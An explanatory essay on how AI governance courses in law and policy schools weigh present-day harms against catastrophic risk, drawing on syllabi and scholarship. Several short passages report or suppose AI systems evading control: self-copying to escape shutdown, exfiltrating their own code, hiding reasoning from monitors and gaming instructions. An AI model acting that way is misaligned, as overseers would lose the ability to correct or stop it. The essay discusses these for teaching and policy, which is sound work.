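# Catastrophic AI risk and present-day harms in law and public policy courses

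## What AI governance courses are and how to read a syllabus

AI governance courses are credit-bearing university courses on how law, public policy and institutions should direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. Law schools and schools of public policy run them, sometimes with other departments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists a single Stanford course under law, computer science, communication and political science. The course's 20 lectures cover topics including algorithmic bias, privacy, the European Union's AI Act, copyright, computer chips and existential risk.

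Anyone who plans an AI governance course has to decide how to split a fixed number of hours between two subjects. One is the harm that AI systems already do, for instance when hiring software turns down applicants because of their race. The other is the disasters that more capable systems might bring, such as an engineered pandemic. Teachers, students and outside critics disagree about the split. Much of the public evidence on how courses use their hours comes from syllabi, and nobody seems to have published a count of catastrophic-risk content across law and policy schools. A handful of public syllabi can show what those particular courses assign, but that isn't enough to support a claim about courses in general.

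### Three things that schools call AI teaching

Some AI courses teach students to use AI tools. Munir (2025), in *Integrating Generative AI in Legal Pedagogy*, describes one such course, the one-credit "AI for Lawyers" that the University of Kansas School of Law offered in summer 2025. Munir discusses bias, privacy and fabricated output as obstacles to using the tools well in legal education, which is a different subject from what the law should do about them.

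Doctrinal courses examine how existing bodies of law, such as tort, copyright or privacy, apply to AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Levine and Todd, 2026), a University of Houston syllabus, covers intellectual property, privacy and regulation. *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Ferraro and Jaffer, 2026), from George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School, devotes three of its 13 classes to patents and copyright and three more to "alleged AI harms", which it groups by legal claim, such as product liability, discrimination, defamation and data privacy.

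A governance course starts with the question of which rules and institutions AI needs. It covers existing law along with technical testing of AI models, company policies and international agreements. Harvard Kennedy School's DPI-685 is a typical example. Its course description includes regulation in the EU, the US and elsewhere, labour markets, national security, the geopolitics of computing power, and harms ranging "from privacy and fairness to existential and frontier concerns".

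Real courses can fit more than one of these categories. Ferraro and Jaffer spend their last four classes on state, federal and European regulation, which would also suit a governance course. Usdan's *Generative AI* (2025) combines workshops on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT with a second part on societal implications and public policy.

Course titles are also a poor guide, because "AI governance" has a separate meaning in business. FSU Law's *AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance* covers the duties of company boards, disclosure under federal securities law, and risks from vendors and data. Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025) announces an "AI Governance" class that covers oversight by companies, governments and international bodies. A search for "AI governance" in course titles would therefore find the Florida compliance course but miss Ferraro and Jaffer's course, which includes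 a class on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

### Present-day harms and catastrophic risk

Present-day harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, privacy violations, consumer deception and unsafe products. Ferraro and Jaffer assign real cases on discrimination and privacy. The discrimination case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued a maker of hiring software over how the software screened candidates. A federal court in California let part of the suit go forward in 2024. The privacy case involves the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition, alleging that the company had deployed it without reasonable safeguards.

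(The word "alleged" in Ferraro and Jaffer's class titles is well chosen. A ruling on a motion to dismiss settles whether a claim may proceed, and leaves open whether the software discriminated. A harm can be present-day without anyone having proved it in court.)

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of basic institutions or worse. Existential risk is the part that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover from it. The three kinds of catastrophic risk that come up most in arguments about teaching are loss of control, weapons uplift and power concentration.

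Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. For example, a company might give an AI agent full access to its cloud servers, order it to shut down, and then find that it has already copied itself to machines nobody can trace. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for a severe case. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. They cite a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what the experimenters had presented as its own code. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems could not yet combine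 such abilities well enough to escape control. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

Weapons uplift is the added ability that an AI system gives someone to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. For example, a person with no laboratory training might use a chatbot's help to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. If a library book would have helped as much, there is no uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. They also say it is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials still stops people.

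Power concentration means that AI gives a company, a government or a small group economic or political power that others cannot check. For example, a ruling party that replaced its police and civil servants with AI systems would no longer employ anyone who might refuse an unlawful order.

Cyberattacks are a present-day harm that could also become catastrophic, so timing alone doesn't separate the two categories. Ferraro and Jaffer assign a November 2025 report by Anthropic, an AI developer, on what the company calls the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The same skills, turned on a country's power grid and hospitals at once, could produce a catastrophe. They also bear on loss of control, since Bengio and colleagues list offensive cyber capability among the things that could help an AI system resist attempts to shut it down.

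Market power can also count as either a present-day harm or a catastrophic risk. Persily and colleagues schedule one lecture on how control over computing power, data and the leading AI models can entrench a firm's position, which is a routine concern for antitrust lawyers. If the firm grows until no regulator can discipline it, the subject becomes power concentration. The two kinds of harm differ in scale much more than in timing. Anyone who sorts sessions into present-day harms and catastrophic risks therefore has to state where they put cyberattacks and antitrust, or give them a separate category.

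Even the title of a reading can mislead if the syllabus omits the year. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and market concentration as well as loss of control and biological attacks. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact.

### Five measures of emphasis

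Sessions, or scheduled class meetings, are the easiest part of a syllabus to count. Judging by lecture titles, Persily and colleagues give existential risk part of one lecture out of 20. But the required reading for their opening lecture includes *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. And the lecture with "Existential Risks" in its title has 16 readings, only one of which mentions existential risk in its title. Counting sessions by title therefore misses the reading in the opening lecture and overstates how much of the later lecture is about existential risk.

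Counting pages of required reading gives a finer measure, as long as the count covers the whole syllabus. Ferraro and Jaffer print page counts for nearly every assignment. They assign 10 pages under the heading "Discrimination" and 18 under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Two of the statutes assigned in their later classes on regulation also address these topics. Colorado's AI Act (25 pages) is aimed at algorithmic discrimination, and California's SB 53 (13 pages) covers catastrophic risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), including help with such weapons. Adding these statutes reverses the order, with 35 pages for discrimination and 31 for weapons. Neither count is definitive, though the second at least includes the statutes.

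Whether a reading is required or optional matters when counting pages, because optional items can be very long. The Stanford list includes a 304-page supplementary report on energy and AI, and counting it would make energy look like the main topic of the course. Persily and colleagues label readings "required" or "supplementary" for some lectures but only "readings" for others, so anyone counting has to guess the status of many items. They also tell students that they need only skim one 63-page item, and they assign the same antitrust articles in two lectures, so a careless count would include those articles twice.

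People tend to overlook when in the term a topic is taught. At Stanford, the lecture on existential risk is the last of 20, on December 3. Law students don't have to attend the final two lectures because they clash with the law school's reading period, so they can complete the course without hearing the only lecture that names existential risk. The lecture on bias and discrimination is in the second week, when all students are expected to attend.

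The last thing to look for is assessment, meaning whether students must show that they have learned the topic. Syllabi usually give the form of the assessment but seldom its content. Ferraro and Jaffer set a single exam on the legal and policy issues discussed in class. Persily and colleagues ask law students for a research paper of at least 25 pages on any topic within the subject of the course. Other students design a test for an AI capability of their choice, and the suggestions include deception and fairness. Two students in the same course could therefore earn the same grade even if one wrote only about bias and the other only about loss of control.

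These measures can pull apart within a single course. Take an invented one with 12 weekly sessions and 400 pages of required reading.

| Measure | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Required pages | 60 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Optional pages | 90 | 0 |
| Place in the term | Weeks 3 to 5 | Week 12 |
| Assessment | Compulsory exam question | None |

Discrimination gets 25% of this course's sessions and loss of control about 8%, but discrimination gets only 15% of the required pages and loss of control 30%. With optional reading included, discrimination is ahead again, at 150 pages to 120. Critics could therefore use accurate figures to argue that the course neglects catastrophe, by citing sessions, or that it is obsessed with it, by citing required pages. Assessment is probably a better guide than sessions or pages to what students take away,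 since many won't read 120 pages that are set for the last week and not on the exam. That is a guess, as the syllabus contains no data on what students read. It is better to report all five measures separately, because combining them into one score would require weights, and it's hard to see how to choose them.

### What a syllabus cannot show

A syllabus is a plan, so it may not match what was taught. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study of US computing courses, notes that its counts describe what instructors documented and that course materials cannot show how they taught it. *Mapping data ethics curricula* similarly notes that its method captures assigned literature, not everything a course teaches. A lecturer might spend half of a copyright class on loss of control over AI because of that morning's news, and the syllabus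 would not show it.

Session titles can also be too vague to classify. *Syllabus for my Spring 2024 AI Law class* (2024), which a law teacher posted online, lists 26 classes. Two are on algorithmic justice and one is on privacy. The last two are both called "AI and Our Future", which could cover extinction, unemployment or better medicine. Judging by titles alone, between zero and two classes cover catastrophic risk, though the four classes on governance might also cover it.

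The same teacher mentions having wanted to add much more, and asks readers what to cut. Most syllabi don't show what the instructor considered and left out, so a topic might be missing because the instructor thought it didn't matter, didn't have time for it, or has a colleague who already teaches it.

Syllabi also change after publication. In *What can a course syllabus tell us about the big questions*, a study of reading lists at the London School of Economics, Meibauer and Phull (2019) point out that online versions can change at a minute's notice. Ferraro and Jaffer warn students that the assignments will probably change during the semester. The Stanford syllabus is dated September 19, 2025, but it lists a newspaper article from November 12, so somebody revised it during the term. Its readings for the final lecture are marked "combined from two previous sessions", but Persily and colleagues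 don't explain why.

Outsiders cannot read the syllabi of some courses. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) analysed only 24 syllabi and attributes the small number to paywalls and access restrictions. Often only a catalogue entry is public. Harvard Kennedy School's description of DPI-685 mentions existential risk and privacy but does not list sessions, so none of the five measures can be applied to it with confidence. Suffolk University's entry for *Emerging AI Regulatory Frameworks* (2025) mentions data ownership and algorithmic decision-making but no catastrophic risk. Because the entry is only one paragraph long, the omission is weak evidence about what is taught in class.

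Public syllabi are not a random sample of all syllabi. A course template on Open Casebook, a site for free legal teaching materials, lists catastrophic risks in its learning objectives and has the stated aim of helping to build a field of law and AI safety. People with that aim have more reason to publish their materials than an instructor teaching a routine privacy seminar. If many of them publish, catastrophic risk will look more common in public syllabi than it is in classrooms. Measuring the gap would require the syllabi that are still behind a login.

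## The case for putting present-day harms first

A course can give most of its hours to present-day harms and cover catastrophic risk in a class or two, or leave it out. Teachers and scholars have offered four reasons for doing this. Statutes, court decisions and regulators already address present-day harms. Students can learn what happened to specific people who suffered them. Graduates who work on AI will mostly do compliance, privacy and discrimination work. And an injustice that is already happening deserves attention first.

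The reasons don't depend on one another. Someone who expects a catastrophe within 20 years could still want students to learn discrimination law, because those students need jobs next year. Most of the teachers who give these reasons explain why present-day harms are worth teaching without comparing them with catastrophic risk. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, did compare the two in 2017.

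### Statutes, cases and regulators

Nguyen's (2025) University of Florida law syllabus lists nine fields in which students should learn to advise clients about AI, including privacy, employment, consumer protection and torts. All of these have rules to apply and disputes to study, so an instructor can set problems now and mark some of the answers wrong. Nguyen also assigns a textbook on deep learning, so students learn how the technology works as well as the law that governs it.

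Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, calls the common view that law is too slow to keep up with technology misguided. He grants that some statutes age badly. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 fits the internet poorly because Congress wrote it with older assumptions about how electronic communication would work. But the ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces is largely neutral as to technology, so it has kept working without a new statute. A student who has read the commission's case against Rite Aid can apply the same standard to a chatbot that gives customers false information about refunds.

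Teachers can also draw on plenty of foreign law. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) propose a 17-week course with two weeks on law and regulation, in which students compare legal systems and argue a case in a moot court. Their account of Chinese copyright law gives a class three judgments to work with. Courts in Shenzhen and Beijing recognised copyright in AI-generated news articles (2019) and images (2023), but a court in Suzhou refused it in 2024 for images made from simple prompts. Weuts and colleagues conclude that the human contribution decided each case. Students can then argue how a court should rule on a fourth set of facts, and they can do the same with discrimination or privacy claims.

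The approach also works outside law schools. Princeton University's *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy*, listed jointly by the public affairs school and the computer science department, covers intellectual property, administrative law and anti-discrimination law. Students compare these legal questions with technical decisions about designing AI systems. The course requires no technical background.

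This reason depends on what is available to teach, so it gets weaker as legislatures pass laws on catastrophic risk, as California has with SB 53, which Ferraro and Jaffer assign at George Mason. The reason is also weaker than it seems because people who put present-day harms first don't confine themselves to settled law. Calo's own list of policy questions includes how governments would raise revenue if machines took over much of the work that people now pay income tax on. He cites Bill Gates's suggestion to tax robots and the reply that this would penalise innovation, but students have no line of cases to read on this question.

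### Harms with known victims

A legal dispute starts with someone who has a complaint, and present-day harms supply such people. Calo cites *State v. Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin defendant objected to the use of a computer-generated risk score in his sentencing. By Calo's summary, the 2016 decision lets defendants review and challenge their scores but not challenge the algorithm itself. The software was COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Weuts and colleagues use COMPAS as a case study in their opening module, citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the software was significantly more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. With those two sources, a class can discuss both what one man could find out about his own score and a racial pattern that he couldn't have seen from his own case.

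Some teachers who build their courses around present-day cases have explained why. In its *State of AI Ethics Report*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), a non-profit that promotes AI ethics literacy, published interviews with eight people who teach or design technology ethics courses. Dorothea Baur, who teaches professionals in Switzerland, usually has a single block of four or eight hours in each programme. After a very brief introduction to ethics, she spends most of the time on cases such as algorithmic lending, facial recognition and the use of algorithms in court. She advises keeping the subject as applied as possible so that people think about their own work. Daniel Castaño, a law professor at Universidad Externado de Colombia, lectures on theory and then has students analyse the legal and ethical problems of an actual product, which he says brings them as close as possible to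 real situations.

The interviews are useful as statements of purpose, but they can't show what law schools in general do. Castaño is the only law professor among the eight interviewees, the interviews predate ChatGPT, and the interviewer didn't ask anyone to choose between present-day harms and catastrophic risk. Philip Walsh, who teaches philosophy at Fordham University, goes beyond present-day harms and covers the possibility of artificial general intelligence in the same course as privacy and surveillance.

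More recent courses also use known incidents. Duke law professor Nita Farahany published class-by-class accounts of her fall 2025 course on AI law and policy in her newsletter, *Thinking Freely with Nita Farahany*. One class covered AI discrimination that happens "1.1 billion times". Another discussed a bromide poisoning and asked who pays when AI fails. Suffolk University asks what rights and protections individuals should have when an algorithm makes a decision that matters to them.

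The victims of AI systems can be harder to find than this reason suggests. Weuts and colleagues describe a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to penalise female candidates. A woman marked down by such a tool would probably never know why nobody called her. They also describe a feedback loop in predictive policing: the software predicts crime in a neighbourhood, the police send more officers there, the officers make more arrests, and the arrest data then seem to confirm the prediction. This harms the whole neighbourhood, but the harm can't be seen in any single arrest.

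Victims can be hard to identify partly because, as Calo explains, many AI systems are proprietary and their owners have little incentive to open them to scrutiny. Several reports he cites call for changing laws that may impede outside testing, including trade secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A course on present-day harms therefore needs a session on why so many victims remain unidentified. These harms still have an advantage over catastrophic risk as classroom material, because some victims have gone to court and left a record.

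### The work that graduates will do

Bloomberg Government's *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* bases the argument on the work lawyers will do. The article says that as AI spreads through business and government, lawyers will increasingly advise clients on privacy, discrimination, employment and consumer protection. Even students who never practise "AI law" will come across it in ordinary matters, so the article concludes that schools can no longer treat AI regulation as a niche elective.

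Lawyers are likely to have more clients that use hiring software than clients that build frontier AI. Calo wrote in 2017 that as few as seven companies seemed to have AI capabilities far beyond everyone else's. The names have changed, but still only a few companies build frontier AI, while almost any large employer might buy hiring software and need a lawyer to check it. A law school that wants most of its students to use what they learn will therefore teach about hiring software first.

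A similar argument applies to public policy students. Calo writes that governments lack the technical expertise to manage AI and so must either rely on the word of self-interested companies or do nothing. He wants experts in every branch and at every level of government. A city that buys software to screen benefit claims needs someone who can ask the seller the right questions, and that person may well have studied public policy.

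Some of the evidence for demand comes from people with a stake in it. Ryan Carrier, who founded ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI systems, told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that he saw "dramatic demand" for people who could oversee such audits. He also predicted that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would make companies hire more ethics officers over the next five years, and that universities would create courses to train them. Those five years have passed, and universities do run courses of roughly this kind, but a course listing only shows what a school expects employers to want. Job advertisements and graduates' first jobs would be much better evidence.

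Another interviewee, Mathew Mytka, was more doubtful about the market. He expected the commercial opportunity to attract organisations interested mainly in money, and he thought people might win promotions with ethics certificates of unclear value. He was worried about professional training in general, but a law school that advertises a compliance course by citing job prospects should take his concern seriously.

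Counting jobs also leaves out how much each job matters. One legislative aide who drafts a good law on frontier AI might affect more people than a hundred compliance officers. A school can reasonably decide that its first duty is to prepare most of its students for their likely careers, but it doesn't follow that present-day harms are the more important subject.

### The prior claim of existing injustice

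The moral reason for putting present-day harms first doesn't depend on the job market. Merve Hickok, who teaches data ethics at the University of Michigan, told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that courses often neglect power. She said students need to understand the history of civil rights, segregation and colonialism to see how AI is changing society. Weuts and colleagues similarly argue that AI ethics programmes engage too little with historical injustice. They want every module of their course to address justice, equity and inclusion explicitly.

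In one version of the moral argument, a person whom a biased system has wrongly refused a loan is owed a remedy, and that claim is certain and exists now. A possible future victim also has a claim, but its strength depends on how likely the harm is and whether anyone can prevent it. When the harm follows an old pattern of discrimination, society has usually put off the remedy before, and putting it off again adds to the wrong. Neither Hickok nor Weuts and colleagues conclude that these claims come before catastrophic risk. They object that courses neglect injustice, and a course could fix that without dropping a class on loss of control.

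Calo does take that step, though by a different route. In a passage called "On the AI Apocalypse", he asks whether AI is an existential threat, because if it were, working on other AI policy might be pointless. He doesn't think it is, at least in the foreseeable future, and he discusses three ways AI might end humanity.

In the first scenario Calo considers, an AI system kills everyone on purpose, out of hostility or to make room for itself. Calo says this has almost no support in the computer science literature. In the second, a system kills everyone by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, for example by destroying the Earth to get material for paperclips. Calo finds this unlikely because the system would have to be primitive enough to follow one arbitrary goal yet clever enough to outwit all of humanity. People who take the scenario seriously would dispute this because they think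 a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, an idea that Weuts and colleagues teach and take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the third, a malicious person or group uses AI to threaten all of society, perhaps by compromising the security of nuclear weapons. Calo finds this more worrying but thinks the path from there to extinction is narrow.

He also argues that AI already causes pressing problems, and that disproportionate attention to an apocalypse could distract policymakers from them and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects. He borrows the information scientist Solon Barocas's warning of an "AI Policy Winter", a play on the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when funding for AI research dwindled.

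Calo says that how much attention to give a remote but dire threat is a hard policy question in its own right, and that even a remote chance of an AI apocalypse perhaps deserves some attention. He objects only to giving it too much. His position would therefore allow a course to spend one class in 13, and perhaps two, on existential risk.

The argument also depends on the risk being small. Calo says that an existential threat, if real, would seem to dwarf every other policy concern. In 2017 he wrote that nothing in the research pointed towards fully modelling even a lower mammal's intelligence, and that most of the people who raised the alarm had never worked in AI. Neither point is safe to rely on now. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* records that some developers already add safeguards against AI helping people develop weapons, a risk close to Calo's third scenario. An instructor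 who puts the risk as low as Calo did can still use his argument, but needs newer evidence for the estimate.

### Courses at Santa Clara, Florida State and Duke

Three recent law school courses deal mainly with present-day harms, judging by their public descriptions. None of the schools says it chose these topics over catastrophic risk, so the instructors may or may not have acted on the four reasons.

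Santa Clara Law started its AI Governance course in spring 2026, taught by Linsey Krolik and Lydia de la Torre. Students study risk management, bias, privacy, ethics and misuse. The stated goal is to understand how governance can reduce harm while supporting innovation and public trust. It is unclear from the announcement whether "misuse" includes helping people build weapons or only covers fraud and fake images.

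FSU Law divides its course on governance, risk management and compliance into three parts. Students first learn how a company sets up structures to govern its use of AI. They then learn to identify and manage risks to the company, including intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity and reputational risks. Finally, they learn to design, carry out and audit compliance procedures, both in general and for industries such as health care, finance, aviation and energy. Of the three courses, this one best fits the argument from jobs, because a graduate could use much of it in the first month at a hospital or a bank.

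Duke Law's *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy* is a seminar by Farahany whose theme changes each semester. In spring 2026 it covered AI that affects mental privacy, cognitive autonomy (roughly, people's control over their own thinking) and psychological wellbeing. Students looked at recent lawsuits, proposed legislation and regulatory action, and at how fields from consumer protection to constitutional law address these effects. They wrote a research paper of at least 25 pages. The seminar builds on Farahany's general course, much of which she has put online for other teachers to use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Farahany* (2025).

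Duke's seminar is about harms that people already take to court, but according to the course description, it also examines gaps in the law. This makes it a much weaker example for the argument from existing statutes and cases than the Florida State course. It also weakens that argument as a reason to leave out catastrophic risk, because if students can spend a semester on law that legislators haven't finished writing, they could also spend one on loss of control.

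### Frontier AI law and the limits of compliance

One objection to such courses is that they leave graduates unprepared for frontier AI law. A lawyer who has studied only discrimination and privacy may not know what weapons uplift from an AI model is, or how a developer would test for it. Open Casebook's template for a course on AI risks starts from the premise that lawyers can change the direction of AI development. If that is right, graduates who have never studied frontier AI will miss chances to do so. This objection is an inference, because the template doesn't criticise Santa Clara, Florida State or Duke, or report any student's complaint about courses like theirs.

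Defenders of these courses can reply that much of the skill carries over to work on catastrophic risk. Florida State's students learn to write and audit compliance procedures, and a frontier developer also needs people who can do that. Courses that mostly cover present-day harms can also include material on advanced systems. Farahany gave a class on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and asked what happens when the AI "catches on". Weuts and colleagues propose a course largely about bias, law and ethics, but their account of how AI systems fail also covers systems that exploit flaws in their instructions and models that might learn to hide their reasoning from monitors.

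The reply works better for procedure than for substance. An auditor who can check that a company followed its testing plan may still be unable to tell whether the plan would have caught a dangerous model. How far the training carries over is an empirical question, and Weuts and colleagues say the field lacks robust evidence about which ways of teaching AI ethics work. Tracking graduates who moved from ordinary compliance work to frontier AI would help answer it.

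A different objection is that some of these courses treat companies' compliance as if it were all of governance. The clearest example is the Florida State description, which approaches AI mostly from the company's side and lists damage to reputation among the risks to manage. Such a course treats a job applicant rejected by a biased system mainly as a source of liability. Weuts and colleagues come close to this criticism when they write that education can turn AI governance "from a compliance exercise into a civic and professional practice". They also cite earlier research on how universities divide the subject between engineering students, who learn to build AI, and law students, who concentrate on regulatory compliance. But they are writing about AI education in general and don't mention Florida State or quote students who have taken such a course.

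Calo's work shows that someone can be concerned about present-day harms without holding this view of governance. He prefers the word "policy" to "ethics" because official policy is binding. He writes that companies will favour ethical standards because they face no tangible penalty for changing or ignoring them. Compliance courses assume that someone outside the company has made rules with penalties, so they teach one half of the system he wants. The other half is deciding what the rules should be, which includes Suffolk's question about individual rights and Duke's work on gaps in the law.

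Florida State University could also answer that *AI Tools for Compliance and Contracting* is clearly titled as a compliance course and that students can take others. One of the related courses covers the use of AI by regulators as well as businesses and includes employment discrimination. A student who took both would see more than the company's side, but would still spend most of the time on how organisations follow existing rules.

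## The case for teaching catastrophic risk as a legal and policy problem

Other legal scholars want lawyers to work on AI catastrophes before one happens. Three claims support giving the subject a large share of a course: lawsuits cannot repair the worst harms, governments make poor law in an emergency, and lawyers will draft and interpret whatever limits governments set. Most people who make these claims are writing about law or research, and they don't say how many class hours the subject should get. But Kevin Frazier applied the argument to teaching in a template syllabus that any law school can copy. Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught a course on the subject at Harvard in fall 2025.

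### Harms that no lawsuit can repair

Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion makes a model that helps a terrorist group spread a pathogen. If courts value each death at $5 million, 10,000 deaths would use up everything the company has. If ten million people die instead, the company still pays $50 billion, which is $5,000 per death. The fear of lawsuits therefore gives the company no reason to work harder at preventing the larger disaster than the smaller one, and no lawsuits would be possible after human extinction.

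In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) include both parts of this problem in a research agenda for legal scholars. They ask how liability imposed after a harm could limit large-scale risks, and how limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, affects the release of dangerous systems. They think lawyers are well placed to answer these questions because lawyers know both the rules that apply before a harm, such as licensing, and those that apply afterwards.

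Kolt (2024) calls societal risks on this scale "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for rare events with extreme effects. Kolt's examples include drug-discovery software that someone could repurpose to design chemical weapons, and an AI system that malfunctions while running critical infrastructure. He also warns that more capable systems aren't necessarily more trustworthy, even though people are increasingly willing to use them where the stakes are high.

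Some present-day harms are also irreparable. If a faulty risk score adds three years to a defendant's sentence, no court can give those years back. Catastrophes differ in scale, and they could also destroy the courts and companies that a remedy depends on. How much class time this justifies depends on how likely a catastrophe is. An instructor who agrees with Calo that the chance is remote can accept the whole argument about the limits of lawsuits and still give the subject only one class.

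### Law made in an emergency

Harvard Law School begins its account of Lessig and Goldsmith's course with an accident from 1988, when a Cornell doctoral student released a self-copying program that infected about 10% of the computers then on the internet. The damage persuaded early users that they needed organised defences and stronger laws against computer crime. The story supports a wait-and-see approach to AI, since society survived the accident and learned from it. But it gives little reason to wait if the first serious AI accident is one that society can't recover from.

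A dispute from 2026 is a closer example of law improvised under pressure. In June, the US government restricted access to models made by Anthropic, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that it is unsettled whether the Act or the rules apply when a foreigner uses a model hosted in the US. The article leaves open whether the government's technical case was sound, and faults the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging it. On August 3, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, five senators wrote to the administration asking what standards and legal powers it would use to restrict advanced models.

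One badly handled order doesn't show that a law written years earlier would have been better. Legislators who act early may misjudge which dangers matter, and Frazier himself has made a similar point. On the Lawfare podcast *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research*, he discussed his paper arguing for international AI research ahead of regulation, and described existing AI regulation as often under-theorised and under-enforced.

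The argument is stronger as a reason for teaching than as a reason for legislating early. Students can study emergency powers without deciding when anyone should use them. For example, Arbel and colleagues ask whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking", meaning a seizure of property that the US Constitution requires the government to pay for. A class has time to work through that question, which a government lawyer may have to answer within minutes while the model is still running.

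### The people who will draft and interpret the limits

*Mapping AI Policy*, from the research organisation LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The subjects ranged from faked videos and biased decisions to rogue AI systems. People have to draft such bills and work out what they mean.

The definition of a single phrase can decide whether a law works. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a company's servers and a filter stops it. If a serious incident requires actual damage, the company may not have to report the attempt, and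 the regulator could miss an important warning.

Limits on dangerous AI development also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of how US lawmakers might impose such limits, examines challenges based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It advises lawmakers to consider these challenges in advance, because a court could strike down a carelessly written safety rule. A student who has studied only the technical risk would be poorly prepared to prevent that.

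Arbel and colleagues also claim that lawyers already understand a central technical problem. They compare alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, to the principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has different incentives. A salesperson paid for each signed contract may sign up customers who can't pay, and an AI system rewarded on a similar measure may also pursue it at the expense of the intended aim. The comparison is limited because the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit deters a salesperson but may not deter an AI system. Still, it gives law students a familiar starting point, and some researchers now work across the two fields. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), for example, has both legal scholars and researchers from MIT's computer science laboratory as co-authors.

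Few law graduates will draft limits on frontier AI, so the case for teaching catastrophic risk supports an elective at many schools better than a compulsory course at every one.

### Frazier's template syllabus

Frazier published his template, *Regulating AI: Legal and Policy Perspectives*, on Open Casebook, which runs on Harvard's H2O platform. He was then an assistant professor at St. Thomas University in Florida. He explains the need for the course by comparing how quickly AI and earlier inventions spread. The telephone took nearly 70 years to reach 30% of the American public, the internet took about 15, and ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months. Frazier concludes that society has less and less time to develop rules for each new technology and needs "AI emergency planners" who understand the risks.

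His introduction describes a course in three stages. Students first learn about the potentially catastrophic consequences of AI that develops without adequate norms and laws, then study specific threats, and finally study the legal tools for reducing them. The chapters he posted follow a different order. The first is H2O's *Background on AI*, and the second, H2O's *AI and [specific areas of law]*, covers speech, administrative law, international law, liability and contracts. An instructor who taught the chapters as posted would therefore cover a good deal of ordinary law before any chapter on a threat.

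The chapter on information disruption, H2O's *Threat 2*, covers false information and cyberattacks and shows how Frazier combines law with risk. In one exercise, students read *McDonald v. Lawson*, a 2022 federal case about a California law on medical misinformation, and identify how the court defined misinformation and applied the First Amendment. They then assess whether a law against using AI to spread disinformation would survive the same scrutiny. This is close to what students do in a constitutional law class, but with new facts.

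The template is for a 16-week semester, though Frazier admits that it probably contains too much for one. He suggests that instructors drop the first class in a section, which covers background, if their students already know the topic. Most of the grade comes from a project.

| Assignment | Share of grade | What the student produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety project | 60% | A literature review (15%), a memo to an official (30%) and a ten-minute pitch (15%) |
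| Threat exercises | 25% | Memos of two to four pages, of which the best two count |
| Participation | 10% | Class discussion and some optional exercises |
| News briefing | 5% | A five-minute report on a development in AI safety |

For the project, each student picks a short-term or long-term AI risk, proposes one to three ways to reduce it, and works out whether they are feasible. The memo goes to a specific person who could act on the proposal, usually a legislator or agency official. Because short-term risks are allowed, a student could earn 60% of the grade with a project on biased hiring software.

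Students work through a threat exercise in a fixed order. They identify the factors that make a threat more or less likely, then the actors who could change those factors, then what those actors could do. Next, they identify the legal basis for each action and the legal barriers to it. Finally, they explain how to get the actors to act. In an invented example of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, one factor might be outdated software, and the actor might be the federal health department, which could make security updates a condition of payments to hospitals. The student would have to find a statute that allows this, consider how a hospital might challenge it, and say who could persuade the department to act.

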